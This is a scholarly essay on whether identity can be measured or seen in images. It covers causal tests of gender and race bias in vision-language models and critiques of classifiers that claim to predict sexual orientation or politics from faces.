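Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the third premise, the one about dress, by comparing sex with religion. A researcher might try to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding attendance at Sunday Mass fixed. This is easy for one person, since many Catholics skip Mass. But if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, and there would be no reason to expect the word to affect people the same way. Likewise, a woman who never wears a dress is still a woman, but if men and women had always dressed alike, their society would have a somewhat different idea of what a woman is.

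Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that a purely physical idea of sex can't explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. Rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it wouldn't be the same kind of wrong as rejecting women, because attached earlobes have no social meaning and don't affect how people are treated elsewhere.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the first premise as well, if it means that discrimination is nothing more than an effect of race or sex. On this account, "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it, so researchers can't identify discrimination by experiment without a view about how people ought to be treated. In one example, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts. The two differ in more than sex, because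 a skirt means something different on a man. Whether rejecting him more often is sex discrimination depends on what workplaces may fairly expect people to wear.

### Replies from defenders of causal tests

One reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study the effect of perceiving someone's race or sex instead of the effect of the trait itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. This approach suits tests of vision-language models well because the researcher only has to edit a picture.

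Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceptions of race and of the rest of a scene are entangled. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an experimenter shows people a woman waving a stick, either in a tall pointed hat or in a flat one. The pointed hat changes what people see her doing, from moving a stick to casting a spell, as well as adding the belief that she is a witch. The paper cites Freeman's clothing experiments as evidence of a similar entanglement in perceptions of race, although the effect of clothes in those experiments was small.

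Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, offers a different defence. The résumé experiment changes a name, but it tests for racial discrimination rather than prejudice against names because employers treat the name as a signal of race. A researcher can change a signal without knowing how to change race or settling what race is. Clothes can also serve as signals, but they usually signal several things at once. A suit may suggest both that someone is a man and that he is well paid. Weinberger accepts that whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question.

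Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is socially constructed and use that view to make race easier to study. They treat race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, name and neighbourhood. A researcher can expose people to one racial cue, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. Dress would be another element, and a researcher would measure its effect by changing it.

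Kohler-Hausmann objects that the parts of the bundle may not have the same effects when separated. A headscarf may have its effect on a viewer only because the viewer connects it with Islam and with other beliefs about Muslims. This is a good reason not to add up separately measured effects and call the sum "the effect of religion", but each measured effect is still real.

Mossé and colleagues answer the argument by describing gender or race at two levels. If a bird pecks at anything red, one can say that it pecked at an object because the object was crimson or because it was red. The object's colour can be a cause even though changing it from red to blue also changes crimson to some shade of blue. In the same way, "woman" can summarise lower-level features, such as face, body, dress and the norms that connect them. Changing the summary always means changing some of those features, and a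 causal model that represents both levels can account for this.

The summary is useful only if different ways of changing it have about the same effect. The bird responds the same way whether the red object becomes cyan or turquoise, but a vision-language model's output probably depends on whether a researcher changes the face, the clothes or both. If each edit gives a different result, "the effect of gender" has no single value until the researcher says which features count as part of gender. Mossé and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, because it makes researchers state an assumption that others can challenge.

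The constitutive argument therefore refutes the claim that a face-only edit isolates gender or race itself. The edit is still informative, because it shows what changing the face does. A researcher can learn this without deciding whether race is a cause, so the experiment is compatible even with *Causal Agnosticism about Race*, which recommends withholding judgement on that question because the conditions for answering it are often not met.

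The two sides also disagree less about experiments than they appear to. Kohler-Hausmann calls studies that send matched applicants to employers "important and valuable", but objects to the claim that they measure the effect of race alone, without any judgement about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

### Headscarves, saris and wheelchairs

Treating dress as a confounder works badly for headscarves. Faces reveal little about religion, so pictures that vary only the face hardly differ in perceived religion. To find out how a model treats women it identifies as Muslim, a researcher has to vary the scarf or another religious cue. A scarf also hides the hair, so it would help to include pictures of the same woman in a hat that covers as much hair. Even then, the results would apply only to visibly Muslim women, and many Muslim women don't wear a headscarf.

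A sari can suggest that the wearer is South Asian and that she has dressed for a special occasion. Replacing it with jeans changes both impressions, so formal clothes from another region would make a better comparison.

Keeping the sari and changing the face causes a different problem, because a sari may look like ordinary formal wear on a South Asian woman but suggest a wedding guest on a White one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe a similar problem, in which a prosecutor reads that a Black man and a White man were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The location is the same in both files, but the prosecutor would expect it for the Black man and be surprised by it for the White man. Kim and colleagues found that models misidentified foods and costumes when the face changed, which suggests that models also interpret objects in light of the person.

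The same object can be a confounder or part of the identity being studied, depending on what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher who blacks out objects to remove the influence of the setting might also black out a wheelchair, which would remove the main cue in a test of how a model responds to disability. In a test of gender bias, however, the wheelchair would be a confounder if more of the men than the women in the pictures used one.

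### The football pitch

The constitutive view is weakest for settings. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write that mathematics is a "male-y thing", meaning that more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. They count such facts as part of what sex means in society. The same is true of football in many countries, so by their reasoning a pitch behind a player might also count as part of being seen as a man.

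Taken this far, the argument would mean that almost no gendered feature could distort a measurement. But some correlations between settings and gender, such as the link between bathtubs and men in OpenImages, have no social meaning and aren't part of gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't offer a test of which features are constitutive.

Their later paper usefully distinguishes the cues that trigger a perception of race from what that perception includes. A sports pitch may lead a viewer to guess that a distant, blurred figure is a man, but once the viewer can see that the player is a woman, the pitch doesn't make her any less of one. Dress is different because people use it to present themselves as men or women, and viewers often treat it as part of that presentation. A researcher measuring a response to gender therefore has good reason to hold the pitch fixed, but less reason to do the same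 with dress.

### A man's face on a body in a dress

When an editor puts a man's face on a photograph of a woman in a dress, the dress can stay identical, but its meaning changes because the picture now shows a man breaking a convention, as with the skirt at the job interview. If a model suggests a lower salary for him, it may be responding to men in general or specifically to men in dresses, and a comparison that changes only the face can't distinguish the two.

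Chen and colleagues checked whether such mismatches could explain their results. In the salary-bracket test, the gap in favour of men was 11.2% when the new face matched the gender of the person originally photographed and 14.8% when it didn't. If models had marked down men's faces on women's bodies more than women's faces on men's bodies, the second gap should have been smaller. The check is reassuring for white coats and office clothes, which men and women both wear, but it doesn't show what would happen with an evening gown.

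A better test would show the model a man's face and a woman's face, each in a suit and in a dress. If the model's output differs between the two faces by the same amount in both outfits, face and clothes affect the output separately. Otherwise, the effect of the face depends on the clothes, and the researcher should report it for each outfit.

### Which comparison answers which question

Causal researchers distinguish a total effect from a direct one. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants did. The gap largely disappeared within departments, because women had more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. Sex may have affected admission through the choice of department, which would make that choice a mediator (a step between a cause and its effect). The total effect of sex on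 admission includes this route, while the direct effect excludes it by holding the department fixed.

Dress can also be a mediator. If a woman wears a cardigan because of what people expect of women, and a model suggests less money for people in cardigans, then gender affects the answer partly through the cardigan. A researcher who treats the cardigan as a confounder and removes it has chosen to measure only the direct effect of gender.

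Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model suggests these salaries:

| | Suit | Cardigan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man's face | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Woman's face | $55,000 | $48,000 |

Suppose also that 70% of male applicants for a job wear suits in their photographs and 30% wear cardigans, while 30% of female applicants wear suits and 70% wear cardigans. Three comparisons then give different answers.

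**The effect of the face** is the difference between the rows, which is $5,000 when the person wears a suit and $2,000 when they wear a cardigan. Chen and colleagues make this comparison, which shows whether the model treats people differently when they dress alike.

**The effect of dress within a group** is the difference between the columns. A suit adds $7,000 for a woman and $10,000 for a man. Kolli and colleagues' clothing swaps measure this kind of effect. It matters to a woman who wants to know how much difference her clothes will make, or to a Sikh man deciding whether to wear a turban in his photograph.

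**The total difference in treatment** compares men and women as they actually appear:

$$(0.7\times 60{,}000 + 0.3\times 50{,}000) - (0.3\times 55{,}000 + 0.7\times 48{,}000) = 57{,}000 - 50{,}100 = 6{,}900.$$

A regulator who wants to know whether women receive lower suggestions in practice needs this figure. It doesn't show why they do.

The $6,900 total can be split between face and dress, but the split depends on whose clothes the researcher keeps. If the women keep their own clothes and only their faces change, the average rises from $50,100 to $53,000, so the face accounts for $2,900 and dress for the other $4,000. If everyone dresses as the men do, the face accounts for $4,100 and dress for $2,800.

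Chen and colleagues' salary-bracket test allows a rough version of this comparison with real photographs. In the full set, every photograph appears with both men's and women's faces, so the 12.9% gap comes from the face. In the subset where the faces match the original people, men's faces appear with men's clothes and bodies, and women's faces with women's, so the 11.2% gap is closer to a total difference. Clothes, bodies and settings therefore seem to have added nothing to the gap, though the men and women originally photographed may also have had different occupations.

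None of these comparisons settles which differences are unfair. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes a method that allows effects of race along "fair" routes and removes the rest. By analogy, a restaurant's hiring tool might be allowed to respond to dirty clothes but not to a turban. The method's proponents and critics agree that deciding which routes are fair is a moral judgment.

The total difference also depends on which photographs are used. An employer can't use a gap measured on COCO, which has many sports pictures of men, to predict what would happen with the photographs that applicants send in.

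## Whether a person's identity can be recognised by sight

Classifiers often guess people's gender from photographs much better than chance, and some do the same for sexual orientation or politics. It is tempting to conclude that these identities are visible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier predicts a label well above chance.
2. It does so from the person's appearance.
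3. The label is the person's identity.
4. Therefore the person's identity is visible.

If "appearance" includes make-up and glasses, the argument may show only that people present themselves differently. It would show that who someone is can be seen from the body itself if "appearance" means the shape of the face.

The weak point also varies by attribute. Labels for sexual orientation usually come from the people themselves, but it is unclear whether the classifier responds to their faces. Gender classifiers clearly respond to the person, but their labels are mostly other people's impressions.

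### Predicting sexual orientation from dating photographs

The best-known case is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) describes their method and repeats it with new photographs.

Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 pictures of white Americans who had described themselves as gay or straight on a dating website. They cropped each picture to the face and ran it through VGG-Face, a network built to recognise the same person in different photographs. The network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simpler model learned to predict sexual orientation from those numbers.

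Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the system picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. With five photographs of each person, its accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. People judging single photographs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

Another version of the system received only the positions of points marking the outline of the face and the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. With five photographs per person, it scored 85% for men and 70% for women. People can't easily change the outline of their face, so Wang and Kosinski concluded that gay and straight people's faces differ in shape. They linked this to a theory that hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and how masculine or feminine a face looks.

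A system that scores 91% on pairs can still be wrong about most of the men it rates as most likely to be gay. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, gives an example of 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. Of the 100 men the classifier rates as most likely to be gay, 47 are, compared with seven in a random 100. This makes the classifier dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality, but anyone who assumed that all 100 were gay would be wrong about 53 of them and would miss 23 of the 70 gay men.

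### Make-up, glasses and camera angle

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argue in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that Wang and Kosinski's system may have learned from grooming and photography instead of face shape. They started with the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had published, in which the straight woman seems to wear eyeshadow and the lesbian doesn't, while the gay man wears glasses.

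In a follow-up survey, 8,000 Americans answered 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did. Men and women attracted to their own sex wore glasses more often than straight people did, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than other men to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Among men under 31, they were 75% more likely to have one.

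These answers alone can predict orientation fairly well. Suppose a guesser must say which of two women is a lesbian. If only one wears eyeshadow, the guesser picks the other, and otherwise tosses a coin. If a share $s$ of straight women and a share $l$ of lesbians wear eyeshadow, the chance of being right is

$$s(1-l) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[sl + (1-s)(1-l)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s-l).$$

A rule based on eyeshadow use was right 63% of the time, which implies a gap of about 26 percentage points in eyeshadow use. Adding six questions, about topics such as hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised its accuracy to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's system was 71% accurate for women from a single photograph.

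A real difference between groups can reveal little about individuals. Lesbians in the survey were about four times as likely as straight women to be over six feet tall. But hardly any women in either group are that tall, so when one woman from each group is compared, the taller one is the lesbian only 51% of the time.

The apparent shape of a face in a photograph also depends on the camera angle. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller, which is how Wang and Kosinski described straight men's faces. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below and straight women from above. VGG-Face doesn't fully remove such differences. In tests, Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, could use the numbers it produces to distinguish happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time.

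The survey shows that grooming could produce a score similar to the one for women, but it doesn't show that grooming produced that score. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, and their score of 81% would be harder to reach with a few questions. The claim about camera angles was a conjecture based on average faces, and Leuner was able to test it.

### What the replications found

Leuner gathered 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from dating websites, without limiting them to one country or race. The table shows the percentage of gay-straight pairs that each system got right.

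| What the system received | Wang and Kosinski, men | Wang and Kosinski, women | Leuner, men | Leuner, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One photograph | 81% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Several photographs (five for Wang and Kosinski, three for Leuner) | 91% | 83% | 78% | 88% |
| Positions of facial points, several photographs | 85% | 70% | 68% | 81% |
| One photograph shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels | – | – | 63% | 72% |

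The system again did much better than chance. But men were easier to classify than women in the original study and harder in Leuner's. That would be surprising if the scores mainly reflected a biological difference in face shape, although the two samples also differ in ethnicity and country.

Camera angle doesn't seem to explain much of the scores. The strongest correlation between sexual orientation and any head angle was 0.16, for sideways tilt in men. Leuner had also left out photographs with the head tipped up or down by more than ten degrees, so large differences in that angle can't account for the scores. Beards and glasses also matter less than the critics suggested. When equal shares of gay and straight men had facial hair, the score for men was 67% instead of 68%, and balancing glasses gave the same result.

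The shrunken photographs are the biggest problem for the face-shape explanation. A picture of 25 coloured squares shows the rough colours of the skin, hair and surroundings, but no jaw or nose. It still gave scores of 63% and 72%, about as good as the positions of facial points from one photograph (62% and 72%). Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered each picture until only a thin border of background remained. The border still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers for the brightness of the red, green and blue channels. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

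Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. The studies do confirm that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but they weaken the case that this information comes from the face. In defence, Kosinski and Wang point to maps showing that their system relied on the face and ignored the background, and to the accuracy achieved from the outline of the face alone, which was over 70% for men and over 60% for women.

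As with the gender labels in COCO, the presence of information in the background doesn't prove that a system given the whole picture uses it, so it is still uncertain what the original system relied on. A high score can't settle the question, because systems that receive no facial features also beat chance.

Kosinski and Wang are right that the privacy risk remains even if grooming explains all of the results. Many people don't know which of their habits are revealing, and may not want to change them.

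### Predicting politics with clothes and make-up removed

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) applied a similar method to the profile pictures of 1,085,795 people. Shown one liberal and one conservative, the system correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges. When the two people had the same age, gender and ethnicity, the system was right 69% of the time. The blog post *Facial recognition technology and political orientation* points out that the 72% figure is not the chance of classifying a single person correctly.

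Kosinski conceded more in an interview with Simmons (2021), saying that the research was "not really talking about faces", because profile pictures also reflect style, image quality and the angle of the head. If so, the 72% accuracy can't show that a person's politics is visible in the face.

Careful cropping can still leave clothes in the picture. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained a network to tell left-wing from right-wing candidates in Danish local elections. They cropped the photographs around the face and removed the colour, since Danish parties use red and blue. A map of the network's predictions showed that it relied on the men's shirt collars. When the researchers cropped the collars out, accuracy for men fell from 65% to 61%.

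In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) tried to remove all self-presentation from photographs of 591 people, mostly in their early twenties, at a private American university. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, took off jewellery and make-up, shaved any facial hair, pulled back their hair and looked straight ahead with a neutral expression. The researchers cropped the pictures tightly and used a questionnaire to measure how liberal each person was. They then subtracted the part of this score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict.

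The system's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with what remained. Kosinski and his co-authors compare this with how well job interviews predict performance at work, but it is too weak to recognise a person's politics reliably. Guessing from the face reduced the typical error by only 2.4% compared with giving everyone the average score. The earlier figure of 72% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.38, and by the same conversion 0.22 corresponds to roughly 62%.

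The evidence that people can do it too is much weaker. The paper's summary reports a correlation of 0.21 for human raters, almost the same as the computer's. But a single rating of each face had a correlation of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The 0.21 comes from averaging 11 ratings for each of 145 faces and is the highest of the 15 correlations reported. With 12 ratings the correlation was 0.16, and with 13 it was 0.02, though on fewer faces. Picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect.

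The system's own result has better support. The researchers applied a model trained on the studio photographs to images of 3,401 politicians in the US, Canada and the UK, and found a correlation of 0.13. The model could not have learned to use hairstyles or ties, because the studio photographs showed neither.

Even with the studio controls, factors other than inborn face shape could explain the results. The system relied partly on the eyebrows, which people can pluck, and cleaning the face with wipes doesn't undo that. The researchers also recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not. Repeating the analysis on the "Caucasian" group alone gave similar results, but that group can include families from different parts of Europe, whose faces and politics may both differ on average.

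Other critics object to the whole line of research. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes predicting mental traits from outward form as a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. In VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*, Alexander Todorov called Kosinski's research "incredibly ethically questionable" because it could lend credibility to governments and companies that want such tools. These are reasons not to build or use the systems, but they don't show that the correlation is false. Kosinski and Wang reply that physiognomists had no good evidence for their claims but may have been right about some by accident.

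### Whether a gender classifier predicts gender

Meister and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to gender. Their classifiers could predict the gender label from a person's silhouette, and even from an image shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with an AUC of 59.2% on COCO and 63.9% on OpenImages. They therefore call gender prediction "a nearly incoherent concept". A classifier that labels someone "female" may be predicting the gender of the people most likely to hold an umbrella or stand in a certain pose, rather than the gender of the person in the picture.

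The objection is convincing for those classifiers, but it doesn't show that classifiers with more information work the same way. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of altered image, so the one that received 49 coloured squares had nothing else to use.

Meister and colleagues' own results suggest that their classifier for whole photographs relied mostly on the person. It did almost as well when they blacked out the background, and what it learned from COCO carried over well to OpenImages. When the person was visible, it was also confident about pictures that went against the usual gender pattern, such as a woman playing tennis.

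When a dataset contains unreliable shortcuts, a high score on it isn't enough to prove that a reliable cue exists, though one still might. To find out whether gender or sex is visible in the face, researchers have to remove the shortcuts.

### Telling sex from the face alone

Burton, Bruce and Dench (1993), in *What's the Difference between Men and Women?*, showed viewers photographs of adults with their hair hidden under a swimming cap. Viewers identified the person's sex correctly 96% of the time. The researchers also measured the faces of 91 men and 88 women, and a formula combining 16 of the measurements was right 94% of the time. No single measurement came close to that accuracy, so the difference between male and female faces lies in many small features together.

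Related experiments by the same group suggest that shape is only part of the explanation. People did considerably worse with laser scans, which reproduce the surface of a face without its skin texture or eyebrows. The look of eyebrows depends partly on grooming, so convention still has some influence on how a face looks under a swimming cap.

The studio photographs of 591 people provide a more recent but rougher check. The 1,188 online raters who judged politics also judged gender, and Kosinski and his co-authors excluded 162 of them for getting the gender of at least two of five faces wrong. If all the raters were equally careful, that failure rate would mean about 87% accuracy per face. The true figure is probably higher, since some online raters click at random. People judged gender far more accurately than politics from the same pictures.

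*Democrats and Republicans Can Be Differentiated from Their Faces*, like Hester and Hehman, contrasts sex, which people judge easily from faces, with less obvious traits such as sexual orientation.

### When the label is someone else's impression

If a gender label records an annotator's guess, even perfect agreement with it may be weak evidence that a model has identified the person's gender correctly. Suppose a collection shows 500 women and 500 men, and 50 of the women have short hair and 50 of the men have long hair. Annotators who judge by hair length will mislabel those 100 people. A model that also judges by hair length will match every label but be wrong about one person in ten.

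The score is circular because the model and the labels rely on the same cue. Removing disputed photographs, as LAGENDA did, can raise the score further because it excludes people whose appearance gives conflicting cues.

Self-reported labels make it possible to detect these errors. Xiang and colleagues could count CLIP's mistakes about long-haired people who use he/him because FHIBE records people's own pronouns. If annotators had assigned the labels by looking at hair, the same answers could have counted as correct.

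But self-reports don't show what the model responded to. In the example with 1,000 people, the model still matches 90% of the self-reports, even though it uses only hair. FHIBE also records hair and dress, so researchers can use it to compare errors among people with different hairstyles.

People disagree about what gender recognition should identify in someone whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Os Keyes (2018) reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that nearly all of it treated gender as having two categories and most of it treated gender as fixed. A system that treats gender as fixed can misclassify a trans person even when it works as designed.

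In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested commercial face-analysis services on 2,450 Instagram photographs whose owners had stated their gender in a hashtag. On average, the services were right about 98% of the pictures tagged as women or men, but only 87% of those tagged as trans women and 70% of those tagged as trans men. The services were wrong about every non-binary person, because "male" and "female" were the only possible answers.

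These systems are now old, and people who tag their photographs aren't typical of everyone who shares their identity. But a better model would face the same difficulties. When a service calls a trans woman "female", it matches her gender and contradicts the sex recorded at her birth, so no single answer can be right by both standards. A non-binary person may also look much like someone who identifies as a man or a woman, in which case a model can't reliably tell them apart from a picture.

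This problem also affects sexual orientation, though less severely. Wang and Kosinski compared only people who called themselves gay or straight. In a survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, about 6% of people identified as gay or lesbian, but 10% of men and 20% of women reported some attraction to their own sex. *Perceiving Sexual Attraction* (2021) reports that viewers' judgements of faces correlated with how strongly the people pictured said they were attracted to women and men. Measuring degrees of attraction suits the subject better than sorting people into two categories, but the correlation doesn't mean that viewers can recognise an individual's orientation.

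### If dress conventions changed overnight

Suppose the men and women of a country swapped their conventions for clothes, hairstyles and make-up overnight, while everyone's body and sense of identity stayed the same.

If two groups exchanged styles of dress overnight, a classifier that had learned to tell them apart by dress with 90% accuracy would drop to 10%. One that had learned from make-up-free faces under swimming caps would be as accurate as before. The accuracy of a classifier that used both dress and faces would fall in between, depending on the weight it gave each.

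Swapping conventions between groups can also separate grooming from other cues in other cases. If straight women and lesbians swapped their eyeshadow habits, the accuracy of the eyeshadow rule would fall from 63% to 37%. Wang and Kosinski's system would probably lose some accuracy too, and the size of the loss would show how much it had relied on grooming. In the studio photographs of 591 people, removing dress and make-up partly separated these cues, and a weak link between faces and politics remained.

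Some cues fall between the two extremes. A tan fades in weeks and muscles shrink in months, so both would still be visible on the first morning but not after a lasting change in how people live.

In Simmons's interview, Kosinski says that an algorithm would soon adjust if liberals started wearing cowboy hats. That is true if someone gives it new, correctly labelled examples, but whoever labels them has to learn people's politics in another way, such as by asking. A conventional cue is therefore useful only to an observer who already knows the convention, and it can stop working even if the people it describes don't change.

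Conventional cues can be good evidence while the convention lasts. Today, a skirt makes it more likely that its wearer is a woman. But a cue that doesn't depend on convention isn't necessarily a cue to identity. A face seen with a swimming cap covering the hair is evidence of sex, and a trans man's face may suggest the wrong gender whatever the clothing conventions are.

The example assumes that "man" and "woman" keep their meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably accept this assumption over one morning but not over a century, because they think conventions of dress are part of what these words mean.

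### Which claims survive

The claim about sex is the strongest. Most adults' sex is visible in the face even without make-up or hairstyle as a guide, and experiments that removed obvious cues support this. Because most people's gender matches the sex recorded at birth, a viewer who guesses gender will usually be right too. But gender identity isn't visible, and most errors involve trans and non-binary people and anyone who dresses against convention.

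Skin colour and other features that people associate with race are also visible, whatever a person wears. The category observers infer from these features depends partly on their society, since students in Japan, Sweden and the United States classified the same faces differently. Observers also agree with people's own descriptions much more often for some groups than for others, so the claim that race is visible may be nearly true of one group but false of another in the same country.

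Nationality is a legal status that a face does not show. A viewer may recognise where a photograph was taken or where a costume comes from, and guess that the person comes from there too. That guess is wrong for tourists and immigrants, and for citizens whose families came from elsewhere.

Religion is recognisable mostly when people display it. A turban or a cross can be strong evidence of religion where people wear it by choice, but its absence is weak evidence. Guesses from faces alone are only slightly better than chance.

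Homes and possessions can reveal large differences in wealth, especially between countries. Models were much less reliable at placing people from similar societies in the right income band. No experiment described here shows that class is visible in a face without clues from clothing or surroundings.

Photographs that people choose of themselves contain information about their sexual orientation and politics. A faint link between the face and politics probably remains when grooming is removed. Nobody has run a comparable test of a classifier for sexual orientation on studio photographs, so it remains unproven that orientation shows in the shape of the face. Neither a viewer nor a classifier can reliably recognise an individual's sexual orientation or politics from one picture.
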